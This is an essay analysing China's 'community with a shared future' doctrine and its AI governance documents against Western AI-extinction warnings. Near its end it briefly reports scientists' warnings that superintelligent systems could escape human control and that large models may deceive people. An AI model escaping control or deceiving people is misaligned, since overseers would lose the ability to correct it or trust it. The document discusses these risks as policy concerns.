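# China's "community with a shared future for mankind" as an account of the shared human interest in AI safety

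## The phrase, its history, and the difference between thin and thick morality

"Community with a shared future for mankind" (*renlei mingyun gongtongti*) is the Chinese Communist Party's name for the world order it says it seeks. Party leaders have used the phrase since 2012. They first applied it to trade and relations between states, and later to most problems that cross borders, including pandemics, climate change, the oceans, nuclear security and the internet. Chinese officials now present governing artificial intelligence as part of the same project, and in October 2023 China issued a Global AI Governance Initiative setting out its principles.

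Western warnings about AI usually take a different form from China's. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Four months later the State Council Information Office, the press office of China's cabinet, published the white paper *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), which called for AI rules that would "guard the red line of human security".

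Both sentences are about a danger to people everywhere, but they may not make the same claim. The American sentence stands alone, and its signatories agreed to nothing else. The Chinese one comes in a passage on economic globalization. The paragraph before it contains an accusation that "some countries" are cutting economic ties with China, and the sentence after it is a call to consider the interests of all countries, especially developing ones. A reader can separate the warning from this context and treat it as the same as the American one. Or the context may be part of what the warning means, so that anyone who accepts it also accepts a view about who should write the world's rules.

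### From Hu Jintao's report to the constitution

The phrase is older than the doctrine. The journalist Qian Gang traced its history through Chinese newspapers and journals in *The Birth of a Foreign Policy Catchphrase* (2019). "Community of destiny" came into Chinese through translations of Stalin, who scorned the idea, and the party's newspaper first printed it in 1965, in an attack on a treaty between Japan and South Korea. The earliest use of the full phrase that Qian could find is from January 1989, when Yang Yunzhong argued in an economics journal that advanced science and technology had joined humanity in a community of common destiny, and that war no longer served its own objectives. People now make a similar argument about AI, that the technology is becoming so powerful that rivals share a fate whether they like it or not.

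Official use developed differently. Hu Jintao, who led the party before Xi Jinping, spoke in 2007 of mainlanders and Taiwanese as a community of destiny "connected by blood". In a 2011 white paper, the government applied the term to countries that globalization had made dependent on one another. Hu (2012) extended it to all of humanity in his November 2012 report to the party congress, *Full text of Hu's report at 18th Party Congress*, which called for more awareness that human beings share "a community of common destiny". Under that heading he made the modest request that countries accommodate the legitimate concerns of others while pursuing their own interests. He also asked for respect for sovereignty and for every people's right to choose its own social system, and promised that China would never yield to outside pressure.

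Xi took up the phrase on his first foreign trip as president, and the State Council Information Office now dates the idea to that trip and leaves Hu out. In a speech to students in Moscow, *Follow the Trend of the Times and Promote Peace and Development*, Xi (2013) said that mankind had "increasingly emerged" as a community of common destiny. This describes how people depend on each other more than they used to, and one can agree with it without agreeing to do anything. But Xi also gave a rule for how states should behave. He said that outsiders should stay out of a country's internal affairs, and that only the wearer of the shoes knows if they fit.

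Qian dates the phrase's rise in the state media to 2015, especially the weeks around Xi's speech to the UN General Assembly that September. In that speech, *Working Together to Forge a New Partnership of Win-win Cooperation*, Xi (2015) called on countries to "create" the community. The phrase had been a remark about interdependence, but now the community was a goal, with a five-point programme covering partnership between equal states, security, development, exchange between civilizations, and care for nature. Under partnership, Xi described sovereignty as including inviolable territory, freedom from interference in internal affairs, and each country's right to its own social system and path of development.

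Xi's language about survival is stronger in *Work Together to Build a Community of Shared Future for Mankind* (Xi, 2017), a speech he gave at the UN's Geneva office in January 2017. He said that Earth is still humanity's only home, that interdependence between countries is "crucial for human survival", and that the world should in time ban and destroy all nuclear weapons. He also called sovereign equality the most important norm between states and restated the programme as five goals: lasting peace, common security, common prosperity, openness between civilizations, and a clean environment.

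Interdependence and non-interference both appear in all four of these texts, Hu's and Xi's, but the two may not be compatible. If one country's reckless AI project could kill people everywhere, it is hard to see how the project is that country's internal affair.

The phrase then entered the party's and the state's basic documents. Xi put it in a section title of his report to the 19th party congress in October 2017, which China Daily's *党的十九大报告(双语全文)* prints in Chinese and English. The constitution that the Communist Party of China (2017) adopted at that congress includes the same commitment, and its opening paragraph names the realization of communism as the party's ultimate goal. In March 2018 the national legislature amended the state constitution. According to China Daily's *Amendment to the Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018), a passage on foreign policy that opens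 with mutual respect for sovereignty and non-interference now closes with the statement that China "promotes the building of a community with a shared future for humanity". That year Yang Jiechi, then the Politburo member responsible for foreign policy, called building the community the overall goal of China's foreign affairs work, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Community of Common Destiny For All Mankind*. A phrase with that rank has more practical effect than a warning does, because diplomats have to show that their projects serve it.

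### The 2023 white paper and the four Initiatives

The first lines of the September 2023 white paper make it seem to be a document about survival. Almost anyone could accept their claims that there is one Earth, that it faces unprecedented crises, and that whether human civilization can survive them is "an existential issue".

In the first chapter, the State Council Information Office writes that self-destruction will follow if the pursuit of power and profit escalates into vicious competition or war. It blames this danger on "certain countries", which it does not name, that seek absolute security and monopolistic advantages. As a remedy, it offers the community, which it describes as China's strategy for reforming the international governance system. It adds that reform does not mean dismantling the system and starting afresh. Its main example is the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas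 infrastructure programme. The Office also ties the human future to the party's domestic record, quoting a party congress that made the community one of the requirements of "Chinese modernization".

The document claims that civilization is at risk, that hegemony is the cause, and that China's proposals are the remedy. Someone might accept the first claim but think the main danger comes from somewhere else, or agree that hegemony is the cause but think China is the hegemon.

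The Office gives AI little space. It complains that "sound governance of artificial intelligence is lacking", lists this among several failures of global governance, and returns to the subject in the passage about the red line. Its criticism of countries that "derisk" their supply chains may be more relevant to AI than either mention. There the Office writes that "non-development is the biggest threat to security", while many people who signed the American statement worry about nearly the opposite, that developers are going too fast. The Chinese sentence is about trade, and it would be unfair to read it as a position on AI laboratories, but it shows that in this doctrine development is part of security, where a Western reader might expect the two to conflict.

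Four programmes carry the idea into practice, and the State Council Information Office's *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026) explains how they divide the work:

- The Global Development Initiative aims to speed up the UN's 2030 goals on poverty, health and growth, with developing countries at the centre.
- The Global Security Initiative asks states to settle disputes by dialogue and to form partnerships in place of alliances, on the ground that no country should seek absolute security at another's expense.
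- The Global Civilization Initiative calls for respect and exchange between civilizations, and rejects the ranking of one above another.
- The Global Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2025, seeks reform of the UN-centred order on the basis of sovereign equality, international law, multilateralism, a "people-centered approach" and practical results.

None of the four focuses specifically on human survival. The Office treats AI mainly as a new field that needs rules, alongside cyberspace and outer space.

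### From "common destiny" to "shared future"

The Chinese phrase has stayed the same, but its English translation has changed. *Mingyun* means fate or destiny, and official translators at first translated the phrase as "community of common destiny". The translation of Xi's 2015 UN speech uses "shared future".

The wording changed unevenly. A day after that speech, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2015) published an English summary that used "Community of Shared Mankind Destiny". In January 2017 the president of the General Assembly was still praising a "community of common destiny of mankind", in remarks that appear in the United Nations' *High Level Meeting on 'Building the Community of Common Destiny of Mankind'*. In *Community of Common Destiny for Mankind*, Stella Chen of the China Media Project, which studies the party's language, dates the change both to 2015 and to "around 2017". Both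 dates make sense if the new wording appeared in 2015 and became established by around 2017.

Chen thinks officials came to see "destiny" as a problem because it sounded inevitable and reminded some foreigners of the "co-prosperity" of expansionist powers. Qian gives much the same explanation. Both say "apparently", and neither quotes an official giving this reason, so it remains a good guess.

In English, a shared "destiny" suggests that a disaster would strike everyone together, while a shared "future" can suggest something people plan. The Chinese word *mingyun* can carry either sense. Qian notes that in classical usage Heaven decides a person's *mingyun*, while Mao in 1945 gave a speech called "Two Chinese Destinies" about a choice between two roads. By choosing "future", the translators played down the sense of a common fate, which is the closest to a warning about extinction.

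The official English text of Xi's 2015 UN speech also obscures a classical reference. It renders an old adage he quoted as an ideal of "a world truly shared by all", while China Daily's *A New Partnership of Mutual Benefit and a Community of Shared Future* (2021) translates the same line as "the land under Heaven belongs to the people". "Under Heaven" is *tianxia*, the classical idea of the whole world as one political unit, which some Chinese philosophers use to develop their own account of what humanity has in common.

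### Common values and universal values

After the adage, Xi named six "common values of all mankind": peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. The party wrote them into its constitution in 2022, China Daily (2022) reported. Yet the party treats talk of "universal values" as a threat. An outsider may well wonder how the two differ, since both include democracy and freedom.

The plainest explanation comes from a text that the party did not intend for outsiders. On 22 April 2013, a month after Xi's Moscow speech, the party's General Office sent officials a notice that became known as Document No. 9. A Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained the text, and ChinaFile published a full English translation as *Document 9* (2013). ChinaFile's editors were confident the text was authentic but unsure whether it represented the views of the whole leadership or of one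 faction. According to the notice itself, the central leadership approved it.

Document No. 9 lists seven false trends. The second is the promotion of universal values "in an attempt to weaken the theoretical foundations of the Party's leadership". The document rejects the claim that Western freedom, democracy and human rights apply to everyone at all times. It is especially critical of people who point out that the party itself promotes democracy, freedom and the rule of law, and who call this "a victory for universal values". It accuses them of blurring the essential differences between two value systems so that the Western one can replace socialism.

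They fear a standard that others can apply to them. If democracy means the same thing everywhere, a foreign government or a Chinese lawyer can judge the party by it. A common value, as the State Council Information Office explained the term in 2023, carries no such risk. The Office wrote that civilizations understand the six values differently and that each country chooses its own system and path. "Democracy is not Coca-Cola", it said, with one country making the syrup for everyone. Decoding China, an online dictionary of Chinese political terms, describes the result as an almost complete redefinition of liberal concepts to fit the party's system.

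Patrick Boehler reported in *Party's attempt to crack whip comes under fire* that the senior scholar Yang Tianshi, an adviser to the State Council, complained that the directive's drafters wrongly attributed people's legitimate calls for reform to hostile forces. The official wording has changed a little. The State Council Information Office's 2026 white paper calls the common values of humanity "a universal guide", so the party evidently accepts the word "universal" for values it has chosen itself.

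The party has a fair point that governments sometimes present their own institutions as the only possible meaning of "democracy", and that people with other histories can reasonably refuse those institutions. But the party's solution lets each government decide what a shared value requires of it, so appealing to that value can't settle any dispute between the government and its critics.

### Thin and thick

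Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, gave the standard vocabulary for this problem in *Thick and Thin* (1994). He starts from television pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989 with signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer understood the signs at once, though he had never lived in Czechoslovakia. The marchers wanted their leaders to stop lying and the police to stop arresting people arbitrarily. A stranger could support them without holding any theory of how to distribute income, because they were not marching for one.

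The stranger and the marchers share a thin morality, which is a minimal set of moral claims that people with very different beliefs can each accept. Thick morality is the fuller set of values that belongs to a particular history, culture or political doctrine. Suppose a child falls into a canal and two neighbours, one devout and one an atheist, hear the splash. Both run to help, and neither needs to ask what the other believes about God. But they may later argue for years about how the parents should raise the child.

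Walzer thought that people begin with a whole way of life, not with a thin morality that they build on. The thin part becomes visible on particular occasions, often in a crisis, and nobody makes moral claims in purely thin terms. The doctrine surrounding a Chinese claim about human survival therefore does not prove that the claim is insincere or that others cannot accept it. Western warnings also come from fuller moral outlooks, even if a one-sentence statement does not show them.

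The distinction also shows what is odd about the six common values. The list looks thin, because it is short and almost no one objects to the words. But "Justice" on the sign in Prague had a content that strangers could recognize and hold a government to. A word that each government may fill as it likes is closer to empty than to thin. (The marchers, moreover, were demonstrating against a ruling communist party. What Walzer took for the moral minimum, the drafters of Document No. 9 would probably have called infiltration.)

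Survival seems a better candidate than democracy for a value that all civilizations share. They may understand freedom differently, but they have much less room to disagree about whether humanity has survived.

Even when two sides accept the same sentence, they may do so for different kinds of reasons. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi. In an overlapping consensus, each party supports a shared principle for its own moral reasons. A modus vivendi is an agreement that each party keeps only because it suits its interests under the present balance of power. Rawls's example of a modus vivendi was religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe, which Catholics and Protestants accepted only while neither could win.

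A modern case is the joint statement by the leaders of the five recognized nuclear powers, including China and the United States, that "a nuclear war cannot be won, and must never be fought". The statement is thin, and governments with opposed doctrines accepted it. We can't tell from the wording why each of them did. If each thinks mass death is wrong by its own moral standards, the agreement could survive a change in military strength. But if they are only afraid of retaliation, a government that found a reliable defence might lose interest in the agreement. The same doubt would arise about an AI agreement between the United States and China as soon as one of them was clearly ahead.

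Three questions can test whether the Chinese language states a thin interest in survival, and all of them apply to Western warnings too.

1. Does a claim keep its meaning when the surrounding doctrine is removed? Someone who has never heard of the Belt and Road should still be able to tell what a "red line of human security" forbids.
2. Can someone who rejects that doctrine accept the claim? A government might refuse the party's view of sovereignty and still sign a sentence about keeping AI under human control, or it might find that it can't sign the one without seeming to endorse the other.
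3. When survival conflicts with the speaker's other aims, which gives way? Foreign inspectors in a national AI laboratory would be a hard case for any state, and an especially hard one for a state that has written non-interference into its constitution.

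## What China's AI governance documents say humanity has in common

Chinese officials start from the widely accepted fact that AI will affect people in every country, while only a few countries build its most advanced forms. They argue that everyone should have a say in the rules because everyone bears the risks, and that if a few countries keep the benefits, the rest bear those risks and get nothing in return. They conclude that every state should have an equal voice in governing AI and an equal chance to develop and use it.

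A dam at the head of a valley shared by several countries would flood all of them if it broke, even if only its owner got electricity from it. The people downstream would want engineers to check for cracks, but they would also want a say in how high the dam can go and a share of the electricity, so it would be odd to treat only the cracks as a common concern.

People outside China make the same argument. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists on Chinese technology policy, Johanna Costigan thinks that China's offer to protect developing countries from exclusion probably carries more weight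 with the majority of countries, which have no leading AI laboratory. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS, supports the official position and presents it as a balance of innovation, security and development, in contrast to approaches that treat governance "solely as a matter of risk control".

The argument takes two steps too quickly, though. First, it moves from people to states, but a villager downstream who distrusts her own government may gain little from its having a say in the rules. An official could fairly reply that only states can make and enforce international rules. Second, it moves from a say in the rules to a right to develop the technology. The people downstream can claim a say over the dam without claiming a right to build their own, and if every country in the valley builds one, floods can start in more places.

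### The eleven proposals of 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road programme. In China Daily's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development*, a foreign ministry spokesperson calls the initiative part of China's effort to advance the community with a shared future for mankind.

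The English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has three opening paragraphs and eleven proposals totaling about 700 words. The phrase "community with a shared future for mankind" appears once, in the second paragraph, as something that AI governance should contribute to. In the same paragraph, the *Initiative* calls on countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security".

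| Subject | What the drafters ask for | Share of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to people | Testing by level of risk, human control, action against terrorist and criminal misuse, care with military AI, use of AI to prevent AI risks | 21% |
| Privacy, bias and ethics | Data protection, non-discrimination, ethical review | 20% |
| Relations between states | Respect for sovereignty, non-interference, no exclusive groups or technological monopolies, decisions by consensus, a UN institution | 30% |
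| Development | Equal rights to develop and use AI, open-source technology, help for developing countries, sustainable development | 18% |
| General aims | Human wellbeing, benefit to civilization, the common values of humanity | 11% |

Some sentences could go in more than one row. The one against using AI to spread disinformation and interfere in other countries, for instance, describes a harm to people as well as a wrong between states. Moving it to the danger row would raise that row's share to about a quarter. Length also doesn't measure importance, since one sentence about human control could matter more than everything around it. But the proportions show how the drafters understood the subject, since they gave nearly half of their proposals to how states should treat each other and who should get to develop AI.

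The clauses on danger are mostly in the fifth proposal. Under it, governments should promote a system of tests based on levels of risk, with "tiered and category-based management", meaning stricter rules for riskier uses. Developers should make AI easier to explain and predict, build it so that others can review, monitor and trace it, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Under the third proposal, countries should act together against misuse of AI by terrorists, "extreme forces" and organized criminals, and all countries, "especially major countries", should be prudent with military AI. Under the tenth, countries should use AI to prevent AI risks.

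The Global AI Governance Initiative does not explain what should happen when a system fails a test or its developer loses control of it. It sets no absolute limits and never mentions extinction or mass death. Its closest reference to human survival is the statement in its opening paragraph that the governance of AI "bears on the future of humanity".

The three proposals on privacy, bias and ethics would fit in almost any country's AI guidelines. The sixth opposes the theft and illegal use of personal information, the seventh opposes discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, and the eighth calls for ethical review and clear lines of responsibility.

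The second proposal is entirely about relations between states. Under it, anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and laws, and nobody should use AI to intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". The ninth is for a gradual approach, consensus, and "full respect for differences in policies and practices". The eleventh ends with support for discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

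The fourth proposal, the longest of the eleven, covers both development and relations between states. It calls for mutual respect, equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system", and the sharing of knowledge and open-source technology. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". It names no country, but the description fits American controls on the export of advanced chips. The other development clauses are in the first proposal, on sustainable development, and the eleventh, on representation and assistance for developing countries.

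So a government that endorsed the whole Initiative would be endorsing a list of dangers, a theory of how states should behave and a complaint about the United States.

### Where the Chinese and English texts differ

The two versions match closely, but the differences are in the passages that matter most here.

The opening paragraph refers in English to the "future" of humanity, but in Chinese to *quan renlei mingyun*, the fate of all humanity. The party's phrase "community with a shared future for mankind" uses the same word, *mingyun*, in Chinese. Chinese speakers often use the sentence's verb, *youguan*, for matters of life and death. The Chinese sentence is therefore graver than the English one and closer to the American statement about extinction, though it still names no particular catastrophe.

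The sovereignty clause is stricter in the Chinese text than in the English. It requires AI suppliers to accept another country's legal jurisdiction as well as obey its laws, so voluntary obedience isn't enough if a company stays out of reach of that country's courts. The Chinese text also opposes using "advantages" in AI technology to manipulate opinion and interfere abroad, where the English refers only to using AI technologies. The word "advantages" directs the clause at countries that are ahead in AI.

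The Chinese text of the fourth proposal twice uses *eyi*, "maliciously", which the English translation omits. The Chinese opposes *maliciously* obstructing other countries' AI development and *maliciously* cutting the global supply chain. The omission makes the English more polite, but it may also make it broader. If two governments agree not to sell a certain model because they fear it would help someone design a pathogen, they have formed a group that keeps others from developing AI, and the English wording seems to rule this out. The Chinese wording might allow it, because the governments acted out of fear and not malice. But *eyi* may instead be an insult that assumes every such group is malicious. The grammar permits both readings, and a diplomat who wanted an agreement could use the first.

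### From the Initiative to the speech of July 2026

China followed the Initiative in 2024 with the Shanghai Declaration, from that year's World AI Conference, and an AI capacity-building plan. The plan turned one sentence of the Initiative's last proposal into a separate programme. According to India's World, it was meant to equip developing countries with AI infrastructure and technical expertise.

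The next major text was Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), released at the conference in Shanghai that July. The 2023 text opens by calling AI "a new area of human development". The Action Plan's first sentence repeats the idea and adds that AI is an important driving force of industrial transformation and "an international public good that benefits mankind".

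Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A lighthouse is an example, because its keeper can't stop passing ships from seeing the light, and one ship's use leaves just as much for the next. Advanced AI doesn't currently meet this definition, since companies charge for access and chips are scarce. Calling AI a public good makes better sense as a claim that countries should not withhold it from each other. That claim fits the official argument about fairness well, but it fits a warning about human survival less well, because supplying a technology to everyone is harder to justify if it might kill everyone.

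Chinese leaders' language about the dangers of AI became stronger in 2026. That July, Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference for the first time. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". Near the end he asked for constant improvement in measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum, calls this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had raised it as a risk of future technologies in general. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, recalls that Chinese leaders used to put safety at the bottom of their remarks or give it "a dutiful nod". She connects the change to Chinese models catching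 up with American ones, because a country near the frontier has more reason to show foreigners that it shares their concerns.

Despite the documents' wording, Arcesati doesn't think it is clear yet that China's leaders worry about the same failures as the international AI safety community.

Xi also addressed the two subjects together, as the 2023 document had. In the sentence after his warning about machines that people can't control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. This was a warning about governments that restrict trade in the name of security. Elsewhere he said that humanity's common values should shape the values of AI, and that countries must prevent "new historical injustice in AI".

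The English text of the speech contains neither the phrase "community with a shared future" nor the word "sovereignty". Officials were still using both six days later, when China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) to announce a new principle of "digital sovereignty" as a step towards "a community with a shared future in cyberspace".

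China also published a summary of the conference as its chair. A chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting and does not bind the guests, but it does show what the host wanted them to be seen discussing. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) has fifteen points, and four of them are about danger. These are much more specific than anything in the Initiative:

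- Leading AI companies should fit their models with guardrails, deploy frontier models safely and guard against "systemic risks".
- More capable models could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport.
- AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, need clear limits on what they may decide, and people must be able to trace what they did.
- Countries should set up crisis management and emergency response on a global scale, to deal with misuse by terrorists and criminals.

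China dropped the Initiative's accusations, replacing its opposition to exclusive groups and monopolies with concern about fragmented governance and a wish for stable supply chains. It kept the call for "equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries", but not the request for prudence with military AI, which is also missing from Xi's speech. The Initiative had singled out the major powers for that request in 2023. Leaving it out is a serious omission in any account of what threatens humanity, since armies are among the most likely users of AI that can kill people.

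Two more documents came out on the day of Xi's speech. The first was an action plan from the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and other departments. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes the plan's eight areas of work, including data, computing power and open-source development. The second was an initiative on AI agents from the internet regulator and other organizations. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* lists the initiative's subjects, including common standards, infrastructure, data protection and safety measures. Costigan noticed that even this technical text has a section on "respecting diverse governance models".

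In 2026 China also hosted APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States. Its members met in Chengdu on 24 July and issued the *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). The forum had the Chinese theme of AI "for good and for all", but the policy language would also suit the US government. In the bilingual text, members welcome market-oriented, innovation-driven policies and encourage open-source models with strong safeguards.

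Xinhua's *Xi chairs APEC meeting, calls for building Asia-Pacific community* (2026) reports that Xi compared the members to "passengers riding the same ship" at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November. Passengers on the same ship share an interest in keeping it afloat, but the four pillars Xi proposed for an "Asia-Pacific community" were economy and trade, connectivity, innovation, and development. The leaders used "Asia-Pacific community" in the title of their joint outlook, published by Xinhua as *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026). The Chinese term there is *gongtongti* ("community"), without *mingyun* ("destiny").

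### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has put more diplomatic work into the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) than into any statement of principles. The government proposed it on 26 July 2025 (CGTN, 2026), and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* says Premier Li Qiang made the proposal in his speech at that year's World AI Conference.

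Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its aim is for AI to develop "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction for the benefit of all humanity", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries signed at the end of the month. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

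The most detailed account of the agreement is by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law. Magliveras (2026) lists four purposes:

1. to develop and apply AI with people at the centre and make it available to all;
2. to expand cooperation and create an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI's development;
3. to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it;
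4. to address AI's risks together and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI.

The fourth purpose is the only one about danger, and the functions that follow do little to serve it. WAICO is to match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, train people, align national strategies, rules and technical standards, support joint research and open-source work, promote global governance in line with the UN's, and cooperate with other organizations. None of these functions is to inspect a laboratory, test a model or stop a dangerous project, though shared standards could make AI safer. The agreement also covers only civilian AI.

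The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and sends inspectors to check that they aren't diverting material to weapons. WAICO has a similar role in helping countries use AI, but it has nothing like the IAEA's inspections. The Global Partnership on AI, which SESEC treats as WAICO's counterpart among the richer countries, has no inspectors either.

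WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council should decide by consensus, but if every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can carry a decision. If all 37 signatories joined and only the minimum of 25 attended, 17 votes would be enough. Each member pays an annual contribution on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. WAICO may also take money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves, and it can earn revenue from its projects.

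Xi told the conference that WAICO "has come into being", and Chinese officials call the first signatories founding members. This was legally premature, because the agreement takes effect only after three states have ratified it. Magliveras, writing in late August, still treated the start of operations as a future event. The low threshold should let WAICO begin soon, but he worries about what happens if few other states follow. With three members, two would be a quorum, so an organization meant for all humanity would be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

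By SESEC's count, 16 of the 37 signatories are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Georgia and Serbia. A Chinese research centre estimates that the 37 together have nearly half the world's people. No European Union member has signed, nor have the United States, Britain, Japan or India, though any state may apply.

WAICO's membership suits the purpose of spreading AI to countries without it, because it includes those countries and at least one supplier. It is less suited to keeping the most advanced systems under control, because most of the countries whose companies build them, apart from China, are not members. Veronika Blablová, in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), concludes that WAICO treats safety and governance as "the distribution of capabilities among states that do not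 have them". For now, she sees it as a way to group together work that China already does country by country, though she adds that it could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese models.

### Which clauses make sense without the doctrine

Deleting the words "community with a shared future for mankind" from the Initiative would change none of its eleven proposals. Xi's speech in July 2026 is close to a test of this, because he omitted the phrase but still called for common values, "true multilateralism" and more help for the Global South. The phrase therefore adds little to these texts, and if the doctrine matters, it does so through particular clauses.

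The clauses about danger make sense without the doctrine. Someone who has never heard of the Belt and Road can understand a request to keep AI under human control, test it more strictly where the risk is greater, and keep it away from terrorists. The main fault of these clauses is vagueness. They don't make clear who must be in control or how much control is enough, and each government will decide for itself who belongs to the "extreme forces". The 2026 points about frontier models and agents are less vague, because a regulator can check whether an agent has limits on what it may do to a power grid. The clauses on privacy, bias and ethics also make sense without the doctrine, although biased software is unlikely to threaten human survival.

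Equal rights to develop and use AI don't depend on Chinese doctrine either, since a Kenyan economist could defend them on grounds of fairness alone. But fairness is a different interest from survival, and the two can conflict. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous in anyone's hands won't want more countries building it. The clause can also be read in a way that is more compatible with safety. The Initiative calls for "equal rules" for all countries, and a strict limit that bound the United States and China as tightly as everyone else would be an equal rule. The Initiative leaves room for such a limit but doesn't propose one.

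The open-source clause is easy to understand but hard to reconcile with the clause about human control, because a developer that has published a model can't recall the copies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another of DigiChina's contributors, points out that the risk of release grows as models become more powerful. The wording has moved closer to her view. In 2023 the drafters wanted AI technologies "available to the public under open-source terms", with no condition attached. By 2026 the chair's statement had added "in a responsible manner", which puts a safety condition on a development aim, at least on paper.

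The appeal to sovereignty contains two claims. One is that a foreign supplier should obey local law, which is an ordinary rule of trade. The other is that each state decides what its social order requires, which is the party's doctrine and not something the rest of humanity already believes. Suppose a chatbot gives a user an accurate account of a strike that her government has censored. Most people would say that it informed her, but her government could say that it interfered in the country's social order, and the second proposal would support that complaint. The clause on common values depends on the same doctrine, since each government decides what the six values mean.

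Readers will judge the clauses against exclusive groups and monopolies differently depending on why they think the United States restricts China's access to chips. The clauses will seem reasonable to those who believe the aim is to hold China back, while those who believe the restrictions keep dangerous technology from spreading will see an attempt to forbid a safety measure. Both groups might want humanity to survive, but they could not settle their disagreement about the chips by appealing to that shared wish.

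## The case that Chinese and Western warnings name the same interest

Two governments that disagree about chips may both want to keep AI systems from escaping human control. People who think Chinese and Western warnings are about the same thing start from this possibility. They grant that the two sides use different words, with "extinction" and "superintelligence" on one side and "human control" on the other. But they think both sides fear machines that people can't correct or stop, and that this fear doesn't depend on a political doctrine.

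The danger from an AI system that escaped human control probably wouldn't depend on how a people's government understands sovereignty. So each government has its own reason to prevent such an escape, whatever else it wants. If machines took power from everyone, a communist party couldn't stay in power and an elected government couldn't protect anyone's rights.

This argument shows only what governments have reason to fear. Evidence of whether people in China do fear it has to come from what they have signed, written and said.

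### Western statements with Chinese signatures

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the quotations are useful but one-sided.

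The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) went further by calling for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released the statement in October and soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. According to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, the Chinese signatories included two scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing: Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu.

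Yao's and Zhang's signatures are stronger evidence than Zeng's, because someone can fear extinction and still oppose a ban. Yao and Zhang accepted the kind of limit on development that the Global AI Governance Initiative omits.

The 2025 statement also comes with a short note on its context, which lists "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" among the concerns, along with extinction. A party that rejects universal values would not define all of those words as an American civil-liberties lawyer would. We can't tell whether the Chinese signatories agreed with every item in the note, but it evidently didn't stop them from signing a warning that Westerners had presented in terms of Western values. A Western scientist might likewise sign a warning presented in terms of Chinese values.

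Researchers have also produced texts that commit their supporters to less. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on how to assess the risk of losing control. Such an agenda is easier to agree on than a ban because it doesn't require anyone to stop development.

### Chinese scientists in their own words

Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. About the long term, he said that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". In a 2024 interview, he said that a superintelligence "will see humans as humans see ants". At a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that science offers no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

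Yao has been most concerned about deception. In June 2025 he warned that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," and he asked for attention to "existential risks".

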